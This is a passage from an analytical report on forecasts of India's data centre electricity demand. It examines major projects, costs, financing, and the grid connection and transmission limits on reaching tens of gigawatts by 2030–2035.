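Consultants and officials disagree more about how soon the industry will grow than about how large it will eventually become. Wood Mackenzie's forecast of 191 TWh in 2040 corresponds to about 31 GW, not far below the official 35.7 GW. But the power ministry expects the industry to pass 26 GW in 2032, while steady growth between Wood Mackenzie's two figures would reach that level only in about 2038. The same steady growth gives 19 GW in 2035. Together with the PwC and BloombergNEF forecasts, that puts the consultants' range for 2035 at 14 to 19 GW, roughly a third of the October forecast.

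### Would data centres still be a small share of demand?

The CEA expects India's peak demand to reach 459 GW and its electricity use 3,365 TWh in FY2036, according to Power Line's *Strategic Framework* (2026). Data centres drawing 50 GW would account for 11% of that peak, and their annual use of 307 TWh would be 9% of the country's electricity use. The 11% figure assumes that every data centre reaches its highest draw during the hour of peak national demand. If they drew their average of 35 GW in that hour, the share would be just under 8%.

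These national totals are older than the July revision. Down To Earth's *India's power capacity to double to 1,121 GW by 2035-36* dates them to 19 March 2026, and they come from the same plan as the data centre figures of 13.6 GW for 2032 and 16.4 GW for 2040. The plan therefore probably includes about 15 GW for data centres in FY2036. Replacing that 15 GW with 50 GW raises the national peak to about 494 GW and consumption to about 3,580 TWh. Data centres' shares of these larger totals are slightly lower, at 10% of the peak and 8.6% of the energy.

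Slower growth in other demand would raise these shares again. Power Line describes an alternative case in which total demand reaches each level a year later. Peak demand in FY2036 would then be about 435 GW, and 50 GW would be 11.5% of that, before any adjustment for the plan's own allowance.

In October, the CEA's chairperson, Prasad, told ANI that growth to 24 to 26 GW would not be much as a percentage of overall demand, and that planners had already included it in their projections, The Tribune reported. But the plan published in March includes only about half of that growth. In July, the power ministry's reply to Parliament still gave the old national peaks, including 388 GW for FY2032, alongside the new 26.3 GW figure, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW to India's power demand*. The CEA may have updated its projections since. Outlook Business reported in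 April that it was reassessing demand and was about to tell states and distribution companies to include data centres in their own plans.

Karandikar of NITI Aayog also expects a small share. The day before The Tribune's report, he said data centres might reach 1 to 2% of India's electricity "in the coming decade or so", according to Mint. Two per cent of 3,365 TWh is 67 TWh, or about 11 GW at the same load factor. Both officials were reassuring, but Prasad's 26 GW would use 159 TWh, or 4.7%, more than twice the top of Karandikar's range. That range is also hard to reconcile with the power ministry's July estimate, which would take data centres to about 6% of electricity as early as FY2032 if total consumption grows at the CEA's average rate. Karandikar put the present share in the United States and Europe at 2 to 5%, which India would well exceed at 50 GW.

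Percentages of national demand are hard to compare across forecasts because each forecaster uses a different total. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use 191 TWh in 2040 and says this will be 7% of India's demand. That implies a national total of about 2,700 TWh, well below what the CEA expects four years earlier. Kumar describes 26 GW as close to a tenth of peak demand, which is correct for today's record of 271 GW. But it would be only 7% of the 388 GW peak projected for FY2032, when the data centres are expected to be running.

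The share of growth is more informative for planning power stations and lines. The CEA's projected peak for FY2032 is 117 GW above the record set in May 2026, and 26.3 GW equals more than a fifth of that increase. The share is similar for energy. If data centres' electricity use rose from about 10 TWh now to 123 TWh in 2030, as in the October forecast, it would account for a fifth of the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects in India over five years. The IEA expects air conditioning to account for about the same share.

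The forecast is also large on a world scale. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the electricity use of the world's data centres will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. India accounts for about 2% of that use today. If it used 123 TWh in 2030, it would account for 13% of the world total and nearly a quarter of the growth since 2025. S&P Global's 57 TWh would require only about a tenth of the growth. By 2035, 50 GW of Indian data centres would use more than 60% as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

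## Which projects stand behind the numbers?

BloombergNEF counts 6.2 GW of data centres that are in operation, ready to start or at a stage in between. If companies built and filled all of them, they would draw about 8 GW from the grid at their busiest, less than half of what the October forecast expects for 2030. The rest would have to come from projects that still lack land, power or permits, or that nobody has proposed yet.

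### How firm is the pipeline?

The table below sorts projects by stage and converts their IT capacity into demand on the grid. The conversion uses figures from the earlier example site, which has a PUE of 1.4 and computers that draw 90% of their capacity in the busiest hour. Each gigawatt of IT capacity therefore needs 1.26 GW from the grid.

| Stage | Counted by | IT capacity, GW | Highest draw from the grid, GW |
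|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | BloombergNEF | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Under construction | BloombergNEF | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Land, power and permits secured | BloombergNEF | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Applied for a grid connection | Reported total | about 11 | about 14 |
| Announced or at an earlier stage | S&P Global | 6–7 | 8–9 |

The applications reportedly total 17 GW. Developers apply for contracted load, which the table puts at an assumed 150 MW for every 100 MW of IT capacity, as in the example. The applications overlap with other rows, because a project that has secured its power must have applied for it first. They are also weak evidence that anyone will build, because a developer can ask for more power than it needs or apply in several places before choosing one.

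S&P Global divides the pipeline differently, into 1.6 GW operating, 5 GW committed and 6 to 7 GW announced or at an earlier stage. Even if companies built all of it, India would have about 13 GW of IT capacity, drawing 16 to 17 GW from the grid. That is less than the October forecast for 2030 and a third of the forecast for 2035. Most of this pipeline is new. S&P Global says companies announced 11 to 12 GW in 2025-26 alone, as much as its committed and announced projects combined.

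So far the announcements have not led to much more construction. Kang and Chauhan estimated that 1.4 GW was being built in mid-2025, and BloombergNEF put the figure at 1.3 GW in October 2026. The two sources may define construction differently, and some of the 2025 projects have since opened. But if India were on course for 20 GW by 2030, one would expect far more capacity to be under construction now than in mid-2025.

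### The largest projects

Google's AI hub near Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh also known as Vizag, is probably the largest project on which work has begun. Google has committed to spending $15 billion on it between 2026 and 2030. AdaniConneX, the Adani Group's data centre joint venture, and Nxtra, the telecoms company Airtel's data centre business, are leading construction. Jacob, who reported from the groundbreaking in April 2026, writes in *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag* that the state has allocated 601 acres across three locations.

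The state's chief minister said there that he expected to inaugurate the project by September 2028. He can only have meant the first phase. Google executive Alexander Smith said in Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028* that the first phase should be running by late 2028 and the full gigawatt within about five years, which means 2031. He was optimistic about going faster, because the first building is often the slowest. Still, on Google's schedule, India's best-known data centre project will be incomplete at the forecast's first deadline.

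The Adani Group is aiming for the most capacity, 5 GW by 2035. In February 2026, its *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* described this as an expansion of an "existing 2 GW national data centre". Very little of that 2 GW existed, as AdaniConneX had only 94.6 MW in operation at the end of September, including 29.2 MW handed over to customers in the previous three months.

Adani's nearer targets are more informative. According to Business Standard's *Adani Enterprises plans ₹35,000-₹40,000 cr annual capex in next two years* (2026), AdaniConneX expects to have 120 to 150 MW operating by March 2027 and to approach 500 MW over the following 12 to 18 months. It is developing 1.4 GW in total and has customers for 1.2 GW. Google's hub is probably part of that, so adding Google's gigawatt to Adani's total would count some capacity twice. The newest order is for 240 MW in Navi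 Mumbai, next to Mumbai. One line of the results announcement in NDTV Profit's *Adani Enterprises Q2 Results* (2026) mistakenly gives it as 240 GW, which is nearly as much as India's record peak demand.

Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, is building data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat. It told shareholders in June that a first phase of 120 MW would open by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Reliance to commission first phase of sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). The same month, it agreed to build Meta a 168 MW data centre there within two years, with an option to expand, as Business Standard's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* reported. Reliance therefore has target dates for 288 MW. It also wants to build "gigawatt-scale" capacity at Jamnagar and a 1 GW counterpart in Andhra Pradesh, for which it signed a memorandum in November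 2025, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre*.

OpenAI's main partner in India is Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the country's largest IT services company. In February, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would be the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's data centre business, starting with 100 MW, with "potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time". In September, HyperVault announced a campus of up to 1 GW in Hyderabad. It has bought 264 acres but will build in phases, at a pace that depends on customers, according to Mint's *TCS’s HyperVault to build 1GW AI data centre in Telangana's Hyderabad*. Financial Express' *TCS bets on governance layer to scale enterprise AI* noted in October that TCS had not disclosed any customer committed to that campus. OpenAI's 100 MW may be meant for Hyderabad, but the companies have not confirmed this.

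Several other gigawatt plans have no known customer or opening date. Singh mentions one for Visakhapatnam by Digital Connexion, a joint venture of Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty. This may be the same project as the one in Reliance's memorandum, since both date from November 2025. A year later ReNew, a renewable energy company new to large data centres, announced a gigawatt plan for nearby Anakapalli, according to Financial Express' *ReNew to invest Rs 80,000 crore in Andhra* (2026).

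| Project | Next phase | Final ambition | Announced cost | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Late 2028, size not stated | 1 GW in about 2031 | $15 billion | Under construction |
| AdaniConneX, all sites | Nearly 500 MW in 2028 | 5 GW by 2035 | $100 billion | 95 MW operating |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 120 MW by end of 2026 | "Gigawatt-scale" | Not stated | First phase due |
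| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW by mid-2028 | Option to expand | Not stated | Agreement signed |
| TCS HyperVault, Hyderabad | No date | Up to 1 GW | $7.4 billion | Land bought |
| Digital Connexion, Visakhapatnam | No date | 1 GW | $11 billion | Announced |
| Reliance, Andhra Pradesh | No date | 1 GW | Not stated | Memorandum signed |
| ReNew, Anakapalli | No date | 1 GW | $7.1 billion | Announced |

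The projects in the table would total roughly 9 or 10 GW if they reached their final targets, after allowing for the overlap between Google and Adani. Only Adani and Reliance have phases with both a size and a date, and these would add about 0.7 GW by the end of 2028.

Microsoft's and Amazon's contributions to the forecast capacity are harder to determine. The Adani Group names Microsoft as a partner for campuses in Hyderabad and Pune, but does not give their size. Usmani (2026) reports in *Renewable energy demand could rise as data centres surge in India* that Amazon, like Google, Meta and Apple, has contracted for renewable power from the supplier CleanMax.

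Those power contracts are a useful check on how much the foreign companies intend to build. CleanMax's contracts total 1.8 GW, roughly a third of all such contracts signed in India over three years, which puts the total at about 5.4 GW. CleanMax's founder, Kuldeep Jain, says a 1 GW AI data centre running on 75% renewable power needs about 3 GW of solar and 3 GW of wind. At that ratio, all the contracts together would cover a little under 1 GW of data centres. The companies may well sign more as opening dates approach, since a solar farm takes less time to build than a large campus.

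Much of the actual construction is on a smaller scale. In October the British operator Colt and its Indian partner RMZ announced that they were building a 64 MW data centre in Navi Mumbai. They had announced their joint venture in 2024 and begun preparing the ground in December 2025, but they started construction after signing a first hyperscale customer, according to *Colt DCS, RMZ begin construction of third data centre* (Ayush, 2026). HyperVault will also build at the pace of customer demand. Land and permits are therefore a fairly poor guide to when a data centre will open, even for the 3.2 GW in BloombergNEF's count that has both.

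### Why build in India?

BloombergNEF ranks India as the most attractive data centre market in Asia-Pacific outside China. Most of the reasons for this ranking could support several gigawatts of demand. Tens of gigawatts by 2035 would be plausible only with demand from other countries, or if Indians used AI far more intensively than they do now.

#### Indian demand

The existing industry grew to serve India's own data use, and Wood Mackenzie expects non-AI capacity to reach about 5.5 GW by 2030. Demand for AI is harder to estimate. OpenAI had more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. If 100 million people each sent 20 short questions a day, and each answer took 0.3 watt-hours, the answers would use 600 megawatt-hours a day, an average draw of just 25 MW.

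Chat alone therefore cannot justify even one of the planned campuses. But making video and running AI agents for hours on a task both take far more computing than a short answer. If a billion Indians each used ten times as much electricity for AI as in this example, the average draw would be 2.5 GW. At a hundred times as much, it would be 25 GW. Indian demand could justify the forecast for 2035, but only if use per person increased many times over and companies ran most of that computing in India.

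*Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports Smith's examples of how the hub might be used, such as screening for diabetic eye disease across hundreds of hospitals and voice tools for India's 22 official languages. The hub will also run Search, Maps and YouTube.

#### Rules on storing data

The Reserve Bank of India has required companies to store financial data in the country since 2018. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers abroad except to countries that the government restricts. KPMG's *India's Data Centre Revolution* (2026), a paper promoting the firm's advisory services, overstates the Act's effect by saying it forces global companies to keep data in India.

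Such rules can keep work in India that Indian customers would otherwise send to Singapore or the United States. OpenAI gives data residency (storing data in the customer's own country) as a reason for its Tata partnership, especially for government work. But the demand these rules add is limited by what Indian customers need, and storing records takes little power compared with running AI. The rules probably account for a few gigawatts at most.

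#### Tax breaks and competition between states

The central government offers tax holidays and allows full foreign ownership of data centres without prior approval. In 2022 it also classified them as infrastructure. States offer cheaper land, faster permits and waivers of electricity duty. Energy makes up about 65% of a data centre's operating costs, according to Kang and Chauhan. Maharashtra charges data centres as industrial rather than commercial customers, which cuts their tariff by about 40%. Karnataka gives its industrial rate to data centres that get at least 30% of their power from renewable sources.

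These concessions seem to affect the choice of state more than the national total. S&P Global scored 19 policies in 11 states and ranked Telangana first, but Tamil Nadu has kept a strong pipeline with a lower score because of its connections and established industry. Telangana's industry minister said his state had competed with five others for the HyperVault campus, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026).

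That competition may also inflate the forecasts. If HyperVault proposed the same 1 GW campus to all six states, and each reported it to the power ministry, adding up the reports would give 6 GW of demand. The ministry has not published its list of proposals, so outsiders cannot check its 26.3 GW figure for such duplicates.

#### Opposition in America and war in West Asia

Jain argues that companies are turning to India because Americans increasingly oppose data centres near their homes, and because war threatens sites in West Asia. Jain sells power to data centres and so has an interest in the argument, but the risks are real. An Iranian strike damaged two of Amazon's data centres in Bahrain in July 2026.

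Demand from the rest of the world is not limited by the size of the Indian market, so it could support tens of gigawatts. There is already some evidence of this demand, as Reliance and Meta say the Jamnagar data centre will serve Meta's global infrastructure. But that data centre is 168 MW, and neither company mentions moving a project from another country. India would also have to compete with every other country that wants the same investment.

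Data centres face some local opposition in India too. *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that residents around Visakhapatnam have resisted Google's project because they fear its effect on the environment. If opposition grows with the number and size of sites, as it has in the United States, India's advantage may shrink as it builds more.

### How fast would India have to build?

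India's data centre capacity grew by about 225 MW a year between 2020 and 2025. Going from 2 GW to 20 GW by the end of 2030 would mean adding 4.5 GW a year for four years, nearly twelve times the 387 MW that opened in 2025. If the forecast refers to peak draw from the grid, India would need about 16 GW of IT capacity, which would still mean adding 3.5 GW a year.

If a data centre takes two years to build, the 1.3 GW now under construction will add about 650 MW a year over the next two years. To add 4.5 GW a year, India would need about 9 GW under construction at any one time, seven times as much as now. It would have to reach that level by the end of 2028, because a data centre started later would not be finished by the end of 2030. Any shortfall before then would raise the pace required in the final years.

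Construction is likely to speed up. AdaniConneX alone plans to add around 350 MW in 12 to 18 months from March 2027, about as much as the whole industry opened in 2025. Developers can also put up several buildings on a campus at once. If every project in BloombergNEF's two pipeline categories opened by the end of 2030, the industry would add 1.1 GW a year, almost three times its 2025 pace, but India would still have only 6.2 GW by then.

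At its November investor conference, the Adani Group said construction and execution capacity were the main constraints on its expansion, according to Business Standard's *Adani Group planning $120 bn in capex over next 5-6 years*. Adani is among India's most experienced builders of ports, power stations and transmission lines, so smaller developers probably face the same problem.

### What would it cost?

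The cost per gigawatt varies more than tenfold, mainly because some figures include the computers and others do not.

| Figure | Cost per GW of capacity |
|---|---|
| Analysts' estimate for ordinary data centres, without computers | $4–5 billion |
| ReNew, Anakapalli | $7.1 billion |
| TCS HyperVault, Hyderabad | $7.4 billion |
| Digital Connexion, Visakhapatnam | $11 billion |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion |
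| TCS's estimate for an AI data centre, with processors | $50–60 billion |

The ReNew and HyperVault figures are too low to include AI processors for a full gigawatt. They probably cover the land, buildings, power equipment and cooling, which cost more for AI than for ordinary computing. Google's $15 billion must cover some computers, but by TCS's estimate a full gigawatt would cost more than three times as much. Google designs its own AI processors and may pay less for them, but the money it has announced up to 2030 probably will not fill the site with computers.

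At $4 billion to $7.4 billion per gigawatt, another 18 GW of buildings would cost about $70 billion to $130 billion, and the computers in them would cost far more. Subtracting HyperVault's building cost from TCS's estimate leaves $43 billion to $53 billion per gigawatt for processors and other equipment. Wood Mackenzie's figures for ordinary data centres imply that about 14 GW of the new capacity would have to be for AI if the total were to reach 20 GW. Equipping that 14 GW would cost $600 billion to $740 billion.

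Together that is roughly $170 billion to $220 billion a year for four years. The whole world invested about $580 billion in data centres in 2025, according to the IEA figure that Singh quotes, so India would need about a third of that every year. Data centre companies have committed to invest $100 billion in India since 2019, by the property consultancy CBRE's count, and they have yet to spend much of it.

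#### Chips

At the rough figure of 2 kW per chip used earlier, 14 GW of AI capacity would power around 7 million chips, about 200 times as many as the IndiaAI Mission's contracts cover. India has no factory that makes advanced AI processors, so it will depend on imports. Reliance, for example, is installing Nvidia's GB300 chips at Jamnagar.

Some of the assembly may move to India. The Adani Group and the American manufacturer Jabil have signed a non-binding agreement to form a joint venture that would build AI servers, racks and cooling equipment, according to Financial Express' *Adani Group, Jabil Inc sign MoU for hardware JV*. Google and Andhra Pradesh announced plans for hardware assembly in December, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). Local assembly could shorten deliveries and lower some costs, but the processors would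 still come from abroad.

For most of the planned capacity, hyperscalers and AI companies will decide where the processors go. They buy chips for their data centres worldwide, so installing more in Jamnagar leaves fewer for sites such as Texas. An Indian developer can finish a building on time and still have to wait for its customer to install the processors.

#### Finance

Data centre buildings alone would cost $18 billion to $33 billion a year up to 2030. The listed companies of the Adani Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, plan to invest about as much in all their businesses combined, at ₹2 trillion to ₹2.2 trillion ($21 billion to $23 billion) a year. Spending that much on data centre buildings would be hard but conceivable, especially with foreign investors.

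Adani's own target of spending $100 billion by 2035 would already strain its budget. It means spending about $11 billion a year, half of the group's planned investment. Adani Enterprises, which holds the group's stake in the AdaniConneX joint venture, plans to spend only about $4 billion a year, including on airports and a plastics plant. The joint venture may raise money separately, but Jefferies expects the group's net debt to reach 3.7 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation this year and next, above the group's own ceiling of 3.5. Mint's *Adani Enterprises returns to profit as revenue jumps 75%* reported in October that Adani Enterprises' shares had fallen more than 20% since July, as shareholders looked for earnings instead of growth plans.

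Rents will have to rise to pay for the more expensive AI buildings. At the average Indian rent of ₹7,400 per kilowatt per month, a megawatt brings in about ₹89 million a year before running costs. That is around a fifth of the cost of building a megawatt in an ordinary data centre, but only 13% of the cost at HyperVault. Adani pays about 7.5% interest on its debt. At that rate, a half-empty AI campus built entirely with borrowed money could not cover its interest from rent at today's average.

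Developers want long contracts before they build, and lenders need to believe that the customers can honour them. OpenAI is the only customer HyperVault has named. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, some $20 billion less than previously indicated, according to media reports cited in Mint's *TCS gets a lift from the anti-AI trade*. OpenAI can probably afford 100 MW in India, but filling the full gigawatt would cost as much as a full year of its revenue.

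## What would the grid need?

India's plans for bulk transmission leave room for 20 GW of data centres, if the country builds the lines on time. The harder problems are local. A campus drawing 1 GW needs its own high-voltage substation, often near a city where the network is already heavily loaded, and the grid has to stay stable when that campus changes its draw within seconds.

### The existing network and the national plan

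India had 510,594 circuit kilometres of transmission lines in July 2026, up from 291,336 in April 2014, according to Prokerala's *Power demand doubles in a decade in India* (2026). A circuit kilometre is one kilometre of one circuit, so a kilometre of towers carrying two circuits counts as two.

The government's main grid expansion plan runs from April 2022 to March 2032. It would add 191,474 circuit kilometres of lines and 1,274 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer capacity, according to a 2024 written answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. One GVA of transformers can carry a little under 1 GW. The plan would also raise the amount of power that can flow between India's regions from 119 GW to 168 GW.

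T&D India puts the cost at ₹9.15 trillion, or about $96 billion. Other figures range from ₹9.12 trillion, which a minister gave Parliament (DT Next, *Centre plans to invest Rs 9.1 lakh crore for electricity network*), to more than ₹10 trillion (Fortune India).

The power minister announced the finished plan in September 2024, five months before his ministry gave its estimate of 5.64 GW for upcoming data centres. The plan therefore cannot have allowed for the present estimate of 26.3 GW, but it may still provide enough capacity. T&D India says the plan is meant to serve a national peak of 458 GW by 2032, and the power ministry now expects a peak of about 388 GW that year. The difference of about 70 GW is more than twice the present estimate for data centres, although spare capacity in one state does not help a data centre in another.

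India is building too slowly to have that network by 2032. Reaching the target of 648,000 circuit kilometres now requires adding about 24,000 a year. Based on a total of 485,000 at some point in 2024, recent additions have been only 11,000 to 14,000 a year. India also fell short in the previous plan period, 2017 to 2022, building 80.6% of the planned lines and 91% of the planned transformer capacity, according to Indian Infrastructure's *CEA notifies draft National Electricity Plan*.

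A newer CEA plan would require building lines at closer to the recent pace. It would add 137,500 circuit kilometres over the ten years to March 2036, at a cost of ₹7.93 trillion, according to Power Peak Digest's *CEA outlines transmission roadmap for 900 GW non-fossil capacity by 2035-36*. The lines would connect solar, wind, hydro and nuclear plants. The two plans overlap, so adding their costs would count some lines twice.

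Transmission for the data centres would cost little compared with the data centres themselves. Fortune India puts the first half of the ten-year plan, meant to serve a peak of 296 GW in 2026-27, at ₹4.25 trillion. That leaves ₹4.9 trillion for the second half, in which the peak rises by 162 GW on the plan's figures or 92 GW on the ministry's newer ones. Each extra gigawatt of peak demand therefore costs ₹30 billion to ₹53 billion in transmission, or roughly $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion. For 18 GW of new data centres, that is $6 billion to $10 billion, around a tenth of what the buildings would cost. This estimate is crude, because much of the plan serves solar and wind farms and none of it covers local distribution. Still, India seems more likely to run short of time to build these lines than of money.

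### How a large data centre gets connected

Most businesses take power from the distribution company's local network. A gigawatt campus needs too much for that. Samir Chandra Saxena, who heads the national grid operator, Grid India, said in February 2026 that such loads would have to connect at transmission level, according to The Indian Express' *Can India’s power system keep up with the explosion in data centres?*

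A higher-voltage line needs less current to deliver the same power, and the heat it loses rises with the square of the current. Delivering 1 GW at 33 kilovolts (kV), a common distribution voltage, takes about 18,400 amperes. At 400 kV it takes about 1,500 amperes, and the losses in the same conductor would be roughly 150 times smaller.

To connect to the grid, a developer can apply to the state's transmission company or, for the inter-state network, to the Central Transmission Utility (CTU), which plans that network. Power Peak Digest's *CTU finalises procedure for ISTS connectivity and network access* (2026) sets out the rules that the CTU adopted in April.

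The CTU collects each month's applications and ranks them by time of arrival. Its engineers then run a power-flow study, which models the current in the surrounding lines and transformers with the new load added. They look for overloads in normal operation and after a single line or transformer fails. Pareek and Soonee warn that conventional load models cannot capture how servers, cooling and backup supplies react when the voltage dips. They want developers to disclose this equipment when they apply.

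If the network has room, the CTU has 60 days from the end of the month to approve the connection in principle. If the network needs new lines or substations, the CTU has 90 days, and a higher authority may have to approve the scheme, depending on its cost. Transmission companies then compete in an auction to build it.

The data centre developer signs a first agreement within 30 days of being granted a grid connection and supplies detailed technical data at least a year before connecting. It signs a second agreement before the physical connection is made. Draft CEA rules would also require the data centre to complete a trial run with its protection and communication systems working, according to Energetica India's *CEA Proposes New Grid Connectivity Rules to Support Renewable Energy Expansion* (2026).

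The table adds up the time for a campus that needs new inter-state lines. The construction time, 24 to 30 months, comes from an analyst on GE Vernova T&D India's August call.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the application month | 0–1 |
| Study and approval in principle | 3 |
| Approval of the new lines, and auction | 6 (assumed) |
| Construction | 24–30 |
| Trial run and energising | 1 (assumed) |
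| Total | 34–41 |

Reliance has promised to build Meta's 168 MW data centre in two years. If a developer working at that speed applied for new lines on the day construction began, the building would be finished 10 to 17 months before it got power. To open by the end of 2030, a campus that depends on new lines would have to apply between about August 2027 and February 2028. Many of the projects in the October forecast do not have a site yet.

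#### Why lines run late

Those dates assume that the transmission company finishes on time. The Central Electricity Authority (CEA)'s *National Electricity Plan (Transmission)* (2025) includes industry comments on an earlier draft. Tata Power, which builds lines, wrote that more than half of the projects auctioned to developers had run late and over budget, a figure the CEA did not dispute. Tata Power asked the CEA to extend the usual deadlines from 18 or 24 months to at least 27 or 30.

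The main cause of delay is getting right of way, the permission to run a line across someone else's land. A long line crosses many fields, and a few owners who reject the compensation can hold up the whole line. Tata Power said right of way was a major constraint for almost every delayed item the CEA had listed. Lines through forests need a separate clearance, and some projects end up in court.

The government raised compensation for landowners in June 2024 and moved forest applications online. The CEA and the power ministry also write to district officials for help. These measures may have shortened delays since Tata Power complained, but the network has grown slowly since 2024. To allow for a year's delay, the campus that needs a line by the end of 2030 would have to apply between August 2026 and February 2027.

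In November 2026 the central electricity regulator gave applicants for grid connections the right to withdraw completely, subject to conditions, if they wait two years or more between approval in principle and the final grant, according to Headwaters Wire's *Indian regulator issues fourth amendment to grid connectivity regulations* (2026).

Transformers could also cause delays, since each large one is made to order. Manufacturers are expanding. In June, Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer factory in Vadodara, costing about ₹20 billion, CNA reported. But the factory will take time to build, and it will also supply other countries.

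#### Ways around the wait

Letting large customers connect to both the state and the inter-state network could get them power sooner or give them a second source. Generators and large customers mostly supported the idea when the regulator consulted on it, but Grid India and the CEA opposed it because it would make the network harder to operate and to plan efficiently, according to Power Peak Digest.

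A developer can also open in phases, using the network's available capacity first and adding buildings as new lines arrive. Gerhard Salge, Hitachi Energy's chief technology officer, told the journalist Chowdhary that some developers abroad combine a grid connection with their own generation, and that others are considering operating off-grid at first and connecting later. Phasing suits India's largest projects, whose developers already plan to build gradually. But it makes the 2030 forecast harder to reach, because a campus counted at 1 GW may have only a few hundred megawatts by then.

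A large customer pays a one-time charge of ₹100,000 per megawatt for access to the inter-state network. For 1 GW, that is ₹100 million, or about $1 million, on a project costing at least $4 billion. The charge alone will not discourage developers from reserving capacity in several places, and each unused reservation can lead the CTU to plan lines that nobody needs.

### Why location matters more than the national total

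According to Financial Express, Deloitte expects data centres to add 2 to 3 GW of peak demand by 2030 in each of six leading states, equal to 5 to 20% of each state's current peak. The states are Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Uttar Pradesh, Karnataka, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh.

If six states each added 2 to 3 GW, the total would be 12 to 18 GW, which is more than the 8 to 10 GW of capacity that Deloitte's own forecast gives for the whole country in 2030. The state figures are probably what any one state might face if it won a large share of the projects. Each state still has to prepare for that possibility, so together they may plan for more capacity than the country will get.

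Within a state, the new demand will fall on a few substations. Pareek and Soonee put the peak demand of cities such as Hyderabad, Delhi and Mumbai at between a few gigawatts and about 8 GW, so a single data centre of 100 to 500 MW can be several per cent of a city's load. Mumbai now has 47% of India's data centre capacity. If it kept that share in 2030, the October forecast would put more than 9 GW of data centres there. That is more than the peak demand of any of these cities today, so the forecast can come true only if most new data centres are built elsewhere.

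Developers have been slow to spread out. Amajit Gupta, who heads the fibre-network company Lightstorm, says that about $50 billion of data centres will be built over the next two years, 80% of them in the Hyderabad, Chennai and Mumbai corridors (Mint, *Power grid, digital connectivity key hurdles in India's AI push, say experts*, 2026). He argues that India now has enough good fibre to put data centres far from the sea. His company sells that fibre, but the distance should not be a problem for most uses, because light covers 1,000 km of fibre in about five milliseconds, a delay that few users of an AI model would notice.

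#### The last mile

At the same event Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the data centre company Yotta, said India generates enough power outside the peak months and that the shortage is in distribution. A shortage in distribution matters most for ordinary data centres. The average site in Mumbai is about 12 MW, which the distribution company's network can supply, but a site that size can use up a neighbourhood substation's spare capacity. Laying new cables in a dense city requires permits and digging up streets.

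Smaller cities will face the same problem on a smaller scale. Pareek and Soonee expect the capacity of edge data centres, which are small facilities close to their users, to grow from 60–70 MW in 2024 to about 200 MW by 2027. That is trivial for the national grid, but local networks in these cities have had little reason to prepare for it.

Distribution companies also count outages in minutes and hours, while a data centre can fail within milliseconds, according to Kumar, who runs Chandigarh's distribution company. Extra capacity does not solve this, so even a well-supplied data centre needs its own batteries and generators.

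#### What one campus needs

In an alternating-current system, some of the current does no useful work and only builds up and collapses magnetic and electric fields. The power factor is the share of the total power that is useful. If a campus draws 1 GW (1,000 MW) at its peak with a power factor of 0.95, its transformers must carry 1,000 ÷ 0.95 = 1,053 megavolt-amperes (MVA).

A common standard size for large transformers in Indian substations is 500 MVA. Two of them can carry 1,000 MVA, slightly less than the campus needs, so it must have at least three. Planners also require the supply to survive the loss of any one piece of equipment, a rule known as N-1. If one of three transformers failed, the other two would be overloaded by 5%. The campus therefore needs a fourth transformer, and enough separate lines to meet the same rule.

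The load on the substation depends on what "1 GW" means. If it means IT capacity, the site's peak draw is about 1.26 GW, or 1,326 MVA, and four transformers are still enough. If the operator contracts for 1.5 GW to be safe, the substation has to carry 1,579 MVA and needs five transformers, including one in reserve.

Some planners want more protection. The India Smart Grid Forum, a think tank that the government set up with industry, proposes that AI campuses have dedicated lines able to survive two failures. Its president, Pillai (2026), presented the proposal in *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses*. Grid India has asked for similar protection in coastal areas exposed to cyclones, and the CEA says it will consider this when it plans individual schemes. Visakhapatnam, Chennai and Mumbai are all on the coast.

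At four transformers per gigawatt, 50 GW of campuses would need 200 transformers with a combined capacity of 100 GVA. That is about 8% of the transformer capacity in the ten-year plan. The actual requirement is higher, because power passes through several substations between a power station and a campus.

### Bringing the power from far away

India's best sites for solar power are in the western desert, and most of its data centres are hundreds of kilometres to the south. In November 2026 POWERGRID chose GE Vernova to supply a 6 GW high-voltage direct current (HVDC) link between Barmer II in Rajasthan and South Kalamb in Maharashtra, according to Enerdata's *GE Vernova secures contract for 6 GW HVDC transmission line in India* (2026).

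Ordinary lines use alternating current, which changes direction many times a second. A line has to charge and discharge with every cycle, which takes up more of its capacity the longer it is. Direct current avoids this problem because it flows steadily in one direction. A converter station at one end turns alternating current into direct current, and a station at the other end turns it back.

The Barmer link is bipolar, with one set of conductors at +800 kV relative to earth and the other at −800 kV, so there are 1,600 kV between them. Carrying 6 GW takes a current of 3,750 amperes (6,000,000 kW ÷ 1,600 kV). If one side fails, the other can usually still deliver about half the power. Operators can also set how much power the link carries, whereas power in an ordinary network divides among all available paths.

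HVDC converter stations are expensive, so HVDC is economical only over long distances or under the sea, and supplying towns along the route would take extra stations. Some links also carry less power in one direction than the other. The line from Raigarh, in central India, to Pugalur, in Tamil Nadu, can carry 6 GW south but only 3 GW north. The CEA assumes that new links will carry their full capacity in both directions.

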